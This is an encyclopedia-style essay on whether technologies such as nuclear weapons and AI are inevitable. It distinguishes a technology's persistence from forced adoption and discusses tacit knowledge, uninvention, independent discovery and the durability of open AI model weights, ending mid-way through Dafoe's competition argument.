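# Technological inevitability: the difference between a technology persisting and its adoption being inevitable

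## What does it mean to call a technology inevitable?

Technological inevitability is the idea that some technologies appear, remain or spread whatever people decide about them. Writers have applied it to steam power, electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet, and in the 2020s mostly to artificial intelligence (AI). The idea is part of a long debate among historians, sociologists and philosophers over whether technology follows its own path or people direct it. The debate matters in practice because someone who thinks an outcome is unavoidable has little reason to ask whether it is good.

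In everyday argument, people usually go straight from "AI is here to stay" to "so you must use it". An education blogger, in The 21st Century Principal's *AI Is Not Inevitable No Matter What Ed Tech Tells You* (2026), reports the version common among promoters of classroom software: "AI is here to stay so you might as well accept it". A Bahamian newspaper columnist, in The Tribune's *Artificial Intelligence for over 40s* (2026), calls inevitability a sales pitch that works by making people afraid of falling behind. A researcher at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center, in an essay republished by the technology site Stuff, finds much the same argument in several fields. In national security, the argument is that a country must invest heavily in AI weapons or lose ground to China and Russia, which are already doing so.

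Saying that a technology is "here to stay" means that nobody is going to get rid of it, which is different from saying that the listener must use it. The saxophone, for example, is here to stay, but no one concludes that every musician has to play one.

People also confuse a technology's persistence with the inevitability of its adoption when they debate laws. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, and found that inevitability was one of three recurring ideas. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. Those are good reasons to think that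 AI will persist. Leach reads such testimony as a case against any law that would limit AI's spread, but the reasons are too weak to support that conclusion. Governments restrict who may make explosives even though the instructions are public. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, made a different claim when he said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". That is a forecast about political will, which leaves open whether a pause is possible. Leach presents representative passages rather than counts, so her study is better evidence that senators heard this reasoning than of how much it influenced them.

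### Weak and strong inevitability

The two claims have no standard names, though many authors separate them in one way or another. "Weak" and "strong" will do as labels.

Weak inevitability is the claim that, once a technology exists, no feasible action by any group would make the capability permanently unavailable. The claim is about a capability, not a particular product. If every AI company closed, their chatbots would shut down, but copies of freely downloadable models would survive on private machines, along with the knowledge of how to train new ones. A ten-year shortage would not refute the claim either, because the loss has to be permanent. "Any group" includes all governments acting together, so a defender has to show more than that one country acting alone would fail. "Feasible" is the term most open to dispute. Destroying every computer on Earth is physically possible but clearly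 not feasible, while a treaty covering a handful of chip factories is harder to classify. The capability also need only remain available to someone, so a technology persists even if only two laboratories have it and keep it locked in a vault.

Strong inevitability is the claim that every member of some class of serious actors must adopt the technology or drop out of the class. The claim always concerns a particular field, so it can be true of airlines but not of hairdressers. It is also conditional, since an actor remains free to leave. A single actor that abstains and stays in the class refutes the literal claim, so its defenders often weaken "every" to "nearly every". Strong inevitability is easy to confuse with competitive pressure, the loss that an actor suffers because its rivals have adopted something that it has not. Competitive pressure comes in degrees, and an abstainer may grow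 a little slower or earn a little less for decades. Strong inevitability is the extreme case, in which the loss forces the abstainer out of the class.

Separating the two claims weakens one of Leach's criticisms of the hearings, that the industry contradicts itself by calling AI inevitable while warning that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. Both statements can be true, because existing software may be impossible to withdraw while the speed of further progress, or one country's lead in it, is easy to disrupt. But the industry cannot use the permanence of the software as proof that nobody can affect the speed of progress.

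### Would someone have invented it anyway?

Discussions of inevitability often include another claim, that a technology was bound to appear. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay from about 2009 on the blog The Technium, the writer and former *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly distinguished two senses of "inevitable" that are close to the weak and strong pair. In the first, which he thought trivial, an invention only has to exist once, and sooner or later some tinkerer will build nearly anything that can be built, such as jetpacks or glow-in-the-dark cats. In the second, the invention's use has to come to dominate at least its own corner of the world, with a momentum that people's choices cannot divert.

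The claim that a technology will inevitably dominate is close to strong inevitability, although a technology can dominate a field even if a few respected members do without it. The claim that it will inevitably exist at least once is about invention, whereas weak inevitability is only about whether people could get rid of it afterwards. Kelly's remark on male contraception is closer to the distinction between persistence and adoption. He was certain it would become an option but thought it entirely open whether it would become common.

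The economist Robert Heilbroner made the classic argument for inevitable invention in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He proposed that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, with the steam-mill after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. As evidence, he said that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology seldom leaps ahead (no one experimented with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can forecast in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He thought two things constrained this sequence, what people in each age knew and what they could manufacture. A steam engine, for example, requires some understanding of steam and large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, an accuracy that James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to achieve. Heilbroner claimed only that his case was plausible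 and deserved further study.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), the innovation researcher Matt Clancy borrows the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of rewinding history and letting it run again to see whether the same things turn up. Clancy argues that path dependency, the degree to which early events determine later ones, is probably strong. The number of possible technologies is vast, inventors explore them haphazardly, and a design that gets an early lead, often by luck, tends to extend that lead. But only a small share of possible technologies may be useful, and inventors can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. So he expects that a rerun would greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms would still appear eventually.

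Whoever is right, both weak and strong inevitability remain open questions. A technology could be invented by a fluke and still be impossible to remove, or it could be bound to appear and then go unused. Heilbroner's example is the steam engine that Hero of Alexandria described in antiquity, which remained an expensive toy until long after the ancient world had ended. The distinction matters for AI because "here to stay" can only describe systems that already exist. The fact that nobody can recall today's models does not show whether anyone will invent a much more capable one.

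### Why neither claim entails the other

Persistence and adoption can combine in four ways, and history has at least one plausible occupant for each.

| | Nearly all serious actors adopted it | Most serious actors did not |
|---|---|---|
| **It persisted** | Electricity in manufacturing | Nuclear weapons |
| **It did not persist** | Linear B, the script of the Mycenaean palaces | Greek fire, a Byzantine incendiary weapon |

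Nuclear weapons show that a technology can persist without its adoption being inevitable. The knowledge of how to build them has persisted since 1945, but few states have them, and many states without them remain influential.

The historical evidence is less clear for the opposite case, in which a technology's adoption is inevitable but the technology does not persist. Clerks in the palaces of Bronze Age Greece kept their accounts in Linear B. When the palaces fell around 1200 BC, the skill of writing the script was lost, even though its use had been standard throughout a field. Nobody could read it until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. Because the loss was not permanent, Linear B is an example of interrupted persistence rather than a strict counterexample. Even without a historical counterexample, the fact that every actor must have a technology while it is available implies nothing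 about how long it will be available. If every airline needed a certain component to stay in business, and only a few hundred irreplaceable specialists at one factory knew how to make it, strong inevitability would hold for that component even though a single fire might end the ability to produce it.

The table also records only what happened, whereas both claims are about what has to happen. Even if every factory has electricity, that doesn't show whether factories needed it to survive or adopted it because it was cheap and pleasant and they had no reason to refuse.

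A claim of strong inevitability also needs a date. Kelly's main example was the picturephone, which AT&T demonstrated at the New York World's Fair in 1964, offered commercially, and cancelled ten years later for lack of interest. At its peak it had about 500 paying subscribers. By 2009 Kelly could talk to his daughter in Shanghai by video for free, but he reported that hardly anyone, including his own family, made video calls regularly. Since then they have become an ordinary part of office work. Observers in 1974, 2009 and 2026 would have put video calling in different cells. Without a date, a claim of strong inevitability is close to untestable, because its defender can always say that people who don't use the technology will adopt it later.

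### The missing premises

Getting from "it persists" to "you must adopt it" takes at least four more premises:

1. The technology gives its users an advantage in something that the field competes over.
2. Rivals will in fact use it.
3. The resulting loss to abstainers is large enough to cost them their place.
4. No substitute, shelter or agreement removes that loss.

A substitute is another method that does the job about as well. Shelter is anything that protects a non-adopter from its rivals, such as loyal customers, a subsidy, a licence or distance. An agreement is a joint decision by rivals not to use the technology.

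Whether a company can survive without a technology depends largely on how much money it loses by refusing it. Suppose, for illustration, that freight companies charge $100 for a delivery that costs them $95, and that new routing software saves $2 per delivery. Rivals adopt it and compete the saving away, so the price falls to $98. A company that refuses the software now earns $3 per delivery instead of $5, but it stays in business. If the software saves $8 instead, the price falls to $92, the company loses $3 on every delivery, and it will close unless something changes. In both cases the software persists, helps its users and spreads to every rival, but only the larger saving can drive a company that refuses it out of business. Even then, the company may survive if it serves an island that no rival visits, or if its customers will pay extra for a driver who knows them.

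Persistence gives this argument some support, so the everyday step from persistence to inevitability is partly reasonable. Rivals can use a technology only if it is available. Persistence also makes agreements to renounce a technology harder to keep, because each party knows the others can go back to it. But persistence does not show that rivals will use the technology, or how much those who go without it would lose.

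On this view, arguments about AI differ a good deal in quality. People who make the national-security argument at least name rivals and assert that those rivals are already investing. They still need to explain how large the loss would be and why no agreement could remove it. The classroom argument rests instead on the claim that students "are going to use it anyway". Even if they are, a school that keeps AI out of its lessons has not acquired a competitor or suffered a loss. It just cannot control what pupils do at home. The blogger who objects to this argument replies that no technology is inevitable, but the objection doesn't require such a strong claim. A teacher can accept that AI will always be around and still decline to build lessons on it and, like the blogger, press for regulation.

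### "Must", "adopt" and "serious actor"

Much of the persuasive force of strong inevitability comes from three loose expressions.

"Must" is the loosest of these terms because it can express a moral demand, an operational requirement or a prediction, and speakers easily shift from one to another. Critics of technology have long written about a "technological imperative", the doctrine that because people are able to do something, they ought to do it, have to do it, or will do it in time. When the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that technological possibilities are "irresistible to man", he was making a prediction, with some alarm. The French anthropologist Jacques Soustelle remarked of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary", but it is hard to tell which kind of necessity he meant.

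In strong inevitability, "must" is a claim about prudence, meaning that an actor who doesn't adopt the technology will lose its place. Testing this claim requires comparing what happens to adopters with what happens to similar actors who abstain, given what each of them wants. User counts help test a prediction that actors will adopt, while a moral claim that they ought to adopt needs an argument about duties, which a survey cannot provide. One of these claims can be true when another is false. Two countries in an arms race may each be prudent to arm, and an observer may correctly predict that both will, even though both would have been better off had neither started. A hospital with no competitor for a hundred miles may owe its patients a better scanner even though nothing threatens its survival.

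People can also hear predictions about themselves and act on them. In MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), the political theorist Langdon Winner warned of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a trend probably will be inescapable if everyone believes it is. He did not measure this effect. If he is even partly right, a rising adoption curve is ambiguous evidence of inevitability, because some adopters may have acted on the forecast rather than in response to real pressure from rivals.

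"Adopt" can mean any use at all, or it can mean reliance. Leach cites a McKinsey figure that around 78% of American businesses use AI for at least one purpose. Both a company in which one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a company that would stop working if its models went offline count toward that figure. If adoption means any use, strong inevitability may well be true in many fields, but it would not matter much, because an actor could start using the technology in an afternoon. Inevitable reliance would matter a great deal, but evidence of some use, such as McKinsey's figure, hardly supports that conclusion.

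The phrase "serious actor" can make the claim empty. Suppose a consultant says that no serious law firm works without AI, and a listener names a profitable, respected firm that does. If the consultant replies that such a firm cannot be serious, adoption has become part of the definition, and the claim would be true of any technology. Anyone making the claim can avoid this by defining the class in advance by some other measure, such as the fifty largest firms by revenue, and by specifying what would count as dropping out and by when. This is harder in some fields. A laboratory that stops building the most capable AI models has by definition left the group that builds them, but it may still have its income, influence and scientific standing.

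### The older dispute

The arguments over AI reflect a dispute between technological determinism and social constructivism. Technological determinism covers the views that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. Social constructivism is the view that people's choices, interests and ideas decide which technologies succeed and in what form.

Karl Marx wrote the best-known determinist sentence in 1847, saying that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Scholars disagree about how literally he meant it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. Heilbroner built his essay around the sentence and defended a "soft" determinism. He thought that machinery strongly shapes the workforce and the kind of supervision that production needs, but doesn't fix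 the political order, since the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using much the same machinery as old-fashioned capitalism. He also cited a caution from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who noted that engineers liked to credit the typewriter with bringing women into office work, even though Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters.

Winner took the side that stresses choice, writing that in technological change "nothing is historically necessary". His example was the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas because, in his account, the electric power industry swayed consumers decades ago. Philosophers who work on the ethics of technology have mostly moved toward Winner's view, but they add that human choices can have results nobody intended. Kelly repeats one of Winner's examples of this, in which Sámi reindeer herders around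 Sevettijärvi, in northern Finland, chose snowmobiles over dogsleds and skis. The snowmobiles brought an upheaval in the herders' social and ecological relations that they had not chosen.

The two camps do not correspond exactly to weak and strong inevitability. A constructivist can accept weak inevitability, since people chose to make the technology and the knowledge of how to make it has since spread. Strong inevitability could arise entirely from the choices of rivals, each of which narrows the others' options, so it does not require technology to have a will of its own. Some determinists identify such competition, both economic and military, as the driving force. Winner's refrigerator example is weaker evidence against strong inevitability than he seems to have supposed. The gas model lost for contingent reasons, but nearly every household in rich countries still got a refrigerator of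 some kind.

Whether a technology seems inevitable therefore depends heavily on how broadly one describes it. Kelly held that telephones were inevitable and the iPhone was not, and that electrification was unavoidable while the choice between alternating and direct current was open. Strong inevitability is easiest to claim for what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity or computing, which have uses across most of an economy and keep improving. Almost every field has some use for them, so the class of serious actors can grow to include everyone. The same breadth makes "adopt" vaguer, since a workshop that hangs one electric lamp and a factory rebuilt around electric motors have both adopted electricity. It also makes the general claim a weaker guide to any particular decision. A head teacher who is sure that pupils will use some form of computing throughout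 their working lives still has to decide whether to sign this year's contract for a chatbot.

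## Can a technology be uninvented?

People usually accept weak inevitability without argument. A group of prominent American defence scholars, for example, wrote of nuclear weapons that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". But people have lost techniques before, and in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that people could also lose the ability to make nuclear weapons.

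A technology has been uninvented when people have lost the ability to make it, so that anyone who wants it again has to reinvent it rather than copy it. Uninvention refutes weak inevitability only if the loss is permanent. Suppose every nuclear weapon disappeared along with everyone who knew how to build one, and a determined state then needed fifteen years to make its own. The bomb would have been uninvented, but weak inevitability would still be true. Testing the weak claim requires finding out how much of a capability survives once people stop practising it, and whether they would regain what they lost.

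### Know-how that documents don't carry

The argument, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts by distinguishing explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by practice and documents alone do not convey. Most adults can ride a bicycle, but hardly any could write instructions that would let a child ride one at the first attempt. Laboratory work also involves tacit knowledge. In a newspaper summary of their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists observed that some procedures are so specific that even an experienced scientist needs a teacher in the room or a long period of trial and error to learn them.

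Explicit knowledge held in thousands of libraries would survive anything short of social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge fades when people stop practising and is lost if the last practitioners die without teaching anyone. Industrial societies lost the Stone Age skill of shaping flint tools, for example. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered it, but they had to work it out without instructions, and nobody can be sure that they strike flint the way Stone Age toolmakers did. If weapons design depends on similar know-how, designers who resumed it after a long enough gap would have the drawings but lack the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested a gap of "say, two generations" as an illustration, not a measured figure.

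MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new design laboratory at Los Alamos, because the work would be easy once factories had produced the nuclear material. The laboratory was first planned for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had thought were details. This shows that textbook physics was not enough, but it doesn't quite show that the missing knowledge was tacit. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged, some of it may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering.

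They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s American designers worked with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said these programs had not made their craft explicit. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25% of it, and they relied on experienced judgement to decide when to trust the program. A newcomer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the country at about fifty. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but gave up because it was "too dynamic."

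Older staff remembered that when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, people came to trust the computer programs more as experienced colleagues left. They lost that confidence when a new test revealed that they had badly underestimated one of the effects of ageing on the weapons.

The interviewees had a motive to say that their judgement depended on testing, because governments were then moving toward a nuclear test ban that threatened their laboratories. Their testimony is more credible, however, because the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to talk up their programs.

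### What the spread of the bomb shows

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected do not fit the pattern we would expect if documents were enough to build a nuclear bomb. In that case, the second country to build one should have found it much easier than the first, and the third easier still.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No predecessor |
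| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no detailed design |

The Soviet atomic bomb project comes closest to testing whether documents alone are enough to reproduce a technology. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and description of the bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it because a copy seemed safer than their own design. Officials questioned why Yuli Khariton, who led the work, needed the 70 people he asked for, but he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, his scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

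Britain had documents to work from and more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission, some of whom helped to write a working manual from memory. A 1944 plan had envisaged an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them on the weapon itself, and the bomb, which was meant to copy the American one, had become a noticeably different design. Later programmes could buy equipment that the pioneers had to build, but building a bomb remained difficult. Iraq spent heavily and bought widely from the mid-1970s but still had no weapon by the Gulf War of 1991, partly because an Israeli air raid had wrecked its reactor ten years earlier and partly because it was short of skilled people.

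These dates reflect both the time taken to design a weapon and the time taken to produce the material for it, which usually needed far more money and labour. A country recovering from the Second World War would have been slow to produce that material whatever its designers knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi also reported two facts that fit poorly with their thesis. As far as anyone knows, every overseas programme that tested a bomb succeeded at the first attempt. And of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, three made the step faster than it had. The need for tacit knowledge seems to have added years of work and thousands of staff to newcomers' programmes, but it did not stop any of the countries in the table.

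The two sociologists concluded that after a long gap, nuclear weapons would have to be reinvented, but that the reinventors would have advantages the Manhattan Project lacked. They would know that such weapons can be built. They could recruit from civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work, where some of the same skills survive. They might also settle for something much cruder than the arsenals that existing programmes set out to build, though nobody can say for certain how much skill that would take.

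### How far can documents go?

The Nth Country Experiment gives more reason for caution about the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few new physics PhDs with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible, though they did not build it. When they needed a test result, they described the test and the laboratory told them what would have happened, so they had some help that published sources could not provide. Even so, two or three people did much of the intellectual work in about three years, using the kind of documents that are far more plentiful today.

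The experiment doesn't contradict the history of the British programme. A small group can produce a plausible design from public documents, but turning it into a working object takes an organisation with many practical skills. The physicists had also studied at universities that still taught the relevant science, so the experiment can't show what physicists could do if nobody had worked on the subject for sixty years.

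Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued in 2007 that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread across many specialties and does not just disappear as a few dozen designers retire. In his view, the end of testing transformed that knowledge rather than simply destroying it. Events since the last US nuclear test, in 1992, give him some support. The government paid for new experimental facilities and better simulations, and the laboratories developed new skills to serve the same purpose as those that lapsed. Officials have certified the weapons every year without exploding one.

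When a capability is spread over many specialties, no single retirement can end it, but anyone who wants to restart it needs all the specialties at once. The United States has had this problem with nuclear testing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how President Clinton ordered the laboratories in 1993 to stay ready to test within two to three years. They ran exercises, kept staff at the test site in Nevada, and maintained a list of retired experts they could call back. A 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory nevertheless concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It cited John Hopkins, a former associate director of Los Alamos, who thought that testing "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

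Not everyone in government agreed. In 2017 the Department of Energy had estimated that it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if officials waived some procedures. People who warn about lost readiness also tend to want money to restore it. But if the pessimists are even roughly right, the richest nuclear power let an important skill decay within thirty years, even though it kept thousands of weapons and was trying to preserve the skill.

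### Taking a whole system apart

Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, sees tacit knowledge as only one part of what a country would have to lose to uninvent nuclear weapons. He treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, such as the belief that the weapons keep a country safe. The network lasts only if politicians fund it, managers recruit for it, and young scientists think it worth a career. A government can reconnect the parts fairly easily if only the links between them break. Once the parts themselves decay, because plants have closed and the people have died, a restart looks much more like a first attempt.

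His main example is the United States in the 1990s. When the Cold War ended, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons and ambitious officers avoided nuclear posts. Safety and environmental problems shut important plants, and one estimate at the time was that relocating the work of one of them, Rocky Flats, would take at least twelve years. This decline happened without anyone deciding to disarm. Congress grew alarmed and ordered a series of reviews, and the government spent heavily to reverse the decline. The episode is good evidence that persistence takes continuous effort, at least for a technology as demanding as this one. It is weaker evidence that such a decline would continue until the technology was lost, since the people in charge noticed and stopped it.

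Ritchie also borrows MacKenzie's thought experiment about a world with no car factories, petrol or roads, where no living person has ever driven and everyone is content with some other form of transport. Its libraries might still hold car repair manuals, but in a real sense that world would have uninvented the car.

It would not have made cars permanently unavailable, though, and Ritchie does not claim that disarmament could do this for nuclear weapons. He accepts that a disarmed state would probably succeed in rearming if it made this a national priority, whatever the time and cost. But he thinks disarmament can make rearmament slow and difficult. Slow rearmament is also easier to monitor. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, and thought that in a world of open borders and good intelligence, other countries might detect a rearmament effort before it finished.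 They noted that American intelligence had followed even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail.

The most promising way to refute weak inevitability for nuclear weapons is to combine the loss of weapons-building skill with inspections. Lost skill would slow any attempt to rebuild the weapons, which would give inspectors time to stop it. But the inspections would have to continue forever, and no institution has a record that justifies confidence in its ability to do that. The weak claim survives here mainly because permanence is so hard to achieve.

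### Techniques that people have lost

The weapons complex also provides a case of a modern state losing a technique and having to recover it. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that American plants stopped making around 1989. The government needed it again about ten years later, but it had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. The government did recover the technique, but doing so took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that the original workers hadn't known was important, so even perfect records of what those workers believed would have been incomplete.

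Losses in small societies can last much longer. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago, and bone tools, which its people had once made, vanish from the archaeological record some thousands of years later. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how this could happen. Learners copy the most skilled person they know. Most of them end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies those few. A large population has more lucky learners. In the model, the average skill in each generation changes by

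−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much learners vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill grows if N is above a threshold and declines below it. If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 600 learners, and if it is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,700. So a technique that is slightly harder to copy needs a much larger community to keep it alive.

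Critics have disputed both the model and the case. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the size of a people's toolkit depends more on their environment than on their population, and in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues found no consistent link between population and toolkit size in the evidence from other societies. Tasmanians may have stopped making some tools because they were no longer worth the effort. Archaeologists have a hard time telling a lost skill from an abandoned one, because in either case the tools disappear from the archaeological record.

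People usually abandon a technique because they no longer want it and forget it only afterwards, as they did with flint tools once they had metal. In MacKenzie's imaginary world without cars, too, everyone is happy with another form of transport. This suggests that people debating uninvention may be asking the wrong question. If a technology goes away when it stops being useful, it matters little whether the instructions survive, just as nobody worries that the knowledge of how to build a steam locomotive cannot be destroyed.

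That seems right for most technologies, but less so for weapons, because their usefulness depends on who else has them. The only nuclear weapon in a disarmed world could be worth more to its owner than any weapon is today. Unused knowledge can therefore become valuable again when a rival appears, as Japan found in the nineteenth century after a long retreat from firearms. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not think that lost know-how alone could rid the world of nuclear weapons, and they quoted with approval the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky's view that nations ultimately have to be persuaded that they are safer without the bomb.

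### Would someone find it again?

Defenders of weak inevitability also argue that even a complete loss would be temporary. If several people tend to make the same invention at about the same time, no single inventor is essential, and a later generation will rediscover what was lost. The classic evidence for this idea is a list in Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly gives some of the best-known cases in *Progression of the Inevitable*, including logarithms and the prediction of Neptune, which two astronomers made independently in 1846. On The Technium he calls simultaneous invention "the rule not the exception".

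A list of independent discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology between 1999 and 2017 found that separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the successful applications from a comparable period.

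Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it in any year is p, the chance that nobody has done so after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% to 3%, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years is 54% to 67%. Weak inevitability is about permanent loss, so a longer period is a fairer test. At the same rates, the chance that nobody has found the idea after a century is 5% to 13%. Using the patent figure as the yearly rate raises that chance to 98%.

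Clancy acknowledges that the calculation is rough. The rate might rise as related discoveries accumulate, or fall as researchers move on to other topics. The calculation also averages over all ideas, important or not, and he finds that independent discovery is more common for ideas that people already know will be important. Those include nearly all the technologies that anyone would try to uninvent.

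People trying to recover a lost technology have another advantage over its inventors, because they know it once worked. The Soviet government was not convinced that an atomic bomb was worth a huge effort until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima led it to make the bomb a top priority. Britain's success in 1952 similarly persuaded doubters in France that a country did not have to be a superpower to build one. The yearly rates in Clancy's sources probably understate how quickly someone would recover a famous technology, although recovery could still take decades. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

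Independent invention is therefore decent evidence for weak inevitability, at least for major technologies over long periods, but we can infer very little from it about adoption. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone almost simultaneously, and they would have done so even if the telephone had remained a luxury for the rich. The picturephone is an even better example, because inventors kept arriving at the idea for nearly a century before the public wanted it. An artist sketched one in 1878, and the German post office demonstrated working versions in 1938, a generation before AT&T's failed service.

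A reinvented technology may also differ from the one that was lost. Clancy argues that major paradigms tend to reappear but that their timing and details vary, which leaves enormous scope for policy. The British bomb fits this view, since it began as a copy and ended as a different design. Even a technology that is certain to return eventually might not do so until everyone now in government has retired.

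### Which parts of AI could lapse?

AI splits unusually between explicit and tacit knowledge. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download that list. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it. R1 has 671 billion parameters and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

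A copy of R1's weights is identical to the original, and it is the working model rather than instructions for making one. The British scientists who wrote down what they remembered of Los Alamos still had five years of work ahead of them, whereas someone with R1's weights needs only a suitable computer and some free software. To eliminate the model, governments would have to find every copy, including those on disconnected drives in places where they have no authority. The case for weak inevitability is therefore about as strong for R1 as for any technology.

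Model weights are only useful with hardware that can run them. The full version of DeepSeek's R1 needs several expensive data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, although DeepSeek also released much smaller models that run on a laptop. Computers wear out, so if the world stopped making capable chips, the weights would eventually become unusable. But a society would be very unlikely to give up the chips that run its phones and hospitals just to disable old chatbots.

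Models are much easier to lose when their developers keep the weights private. Customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. If the developer erased every copy, the model would be gone, and retraining from the same recipe would produce only a similar one.

The ability to train the most capable new models looks more like a weapons complex. DeepSeek reported that it trained the base model behind R1 on 2,048 Nvidia chips for about two months, and that project was known for its low cost. Meta used up to 16,384 chips for the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024, and it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, most of them unplanned. Published papers explain the general method well, but they are less help in working out why a training run has stalled, a skill engineers mostly learn beside colleagues who have done it before. The equipment is also hard to replace.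 One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

All of this could lapse if governments closed the largest data centres and restricted the chips. The teams would scatter within a few years, and the remaining hardware would age. Anyone who started again would face some of the difficulties Khariton did, because they would have good documents but too few people who had done the work.

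But I would not expect the loss to be as deep as it might be for nuclear weapons, given MacKenzie and Spinardi's own reservations.

Civil nuclear power preserves some of the skills needed to build nuclear weapons. Far more fields preserve AI skills, since cloud computing, computer graphics and statistics all train people in parts of the work. A surviving model that can write and debug software could also teach some of what the dispersed engineers knew, which blueprints have never done. And as long as ordinary computers keep improving, repeating a given training run gets cheaper every year. During a pause that covered only AI, the skills would therefore erode while the hardware became more affordable.

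Governments could therefore interrupt frontier training for years, perhaps decades, but they would have to keep enforcing the interruption because people would not forget how to train the models. Models that people have already downloaded would also remain. A copy of R1 will give the same kind of answers in 2045 as in 2025, and its training data will include nothing that happened in between. Whether anyone still wants it will depend on what else is available by then.

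## When does competition force everyone to adopt?

The political scientist Allan Dafoe makes the best general case for strong inevitability. He published it in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, and restated it in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe was answering the familiar argument that a new technology opens a door but does not force anyone to walk through it. He agreed that technology opens the door, but replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

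In the theory Dafoe calls military–economic adaptationism, people make all the decisions, but competition determines which decisions last. If one group uses a new technology to become richer or better armed, other groups can ignore the technology for a while. But they compete with the first group for land, customers and capital, and in the end they either adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group.

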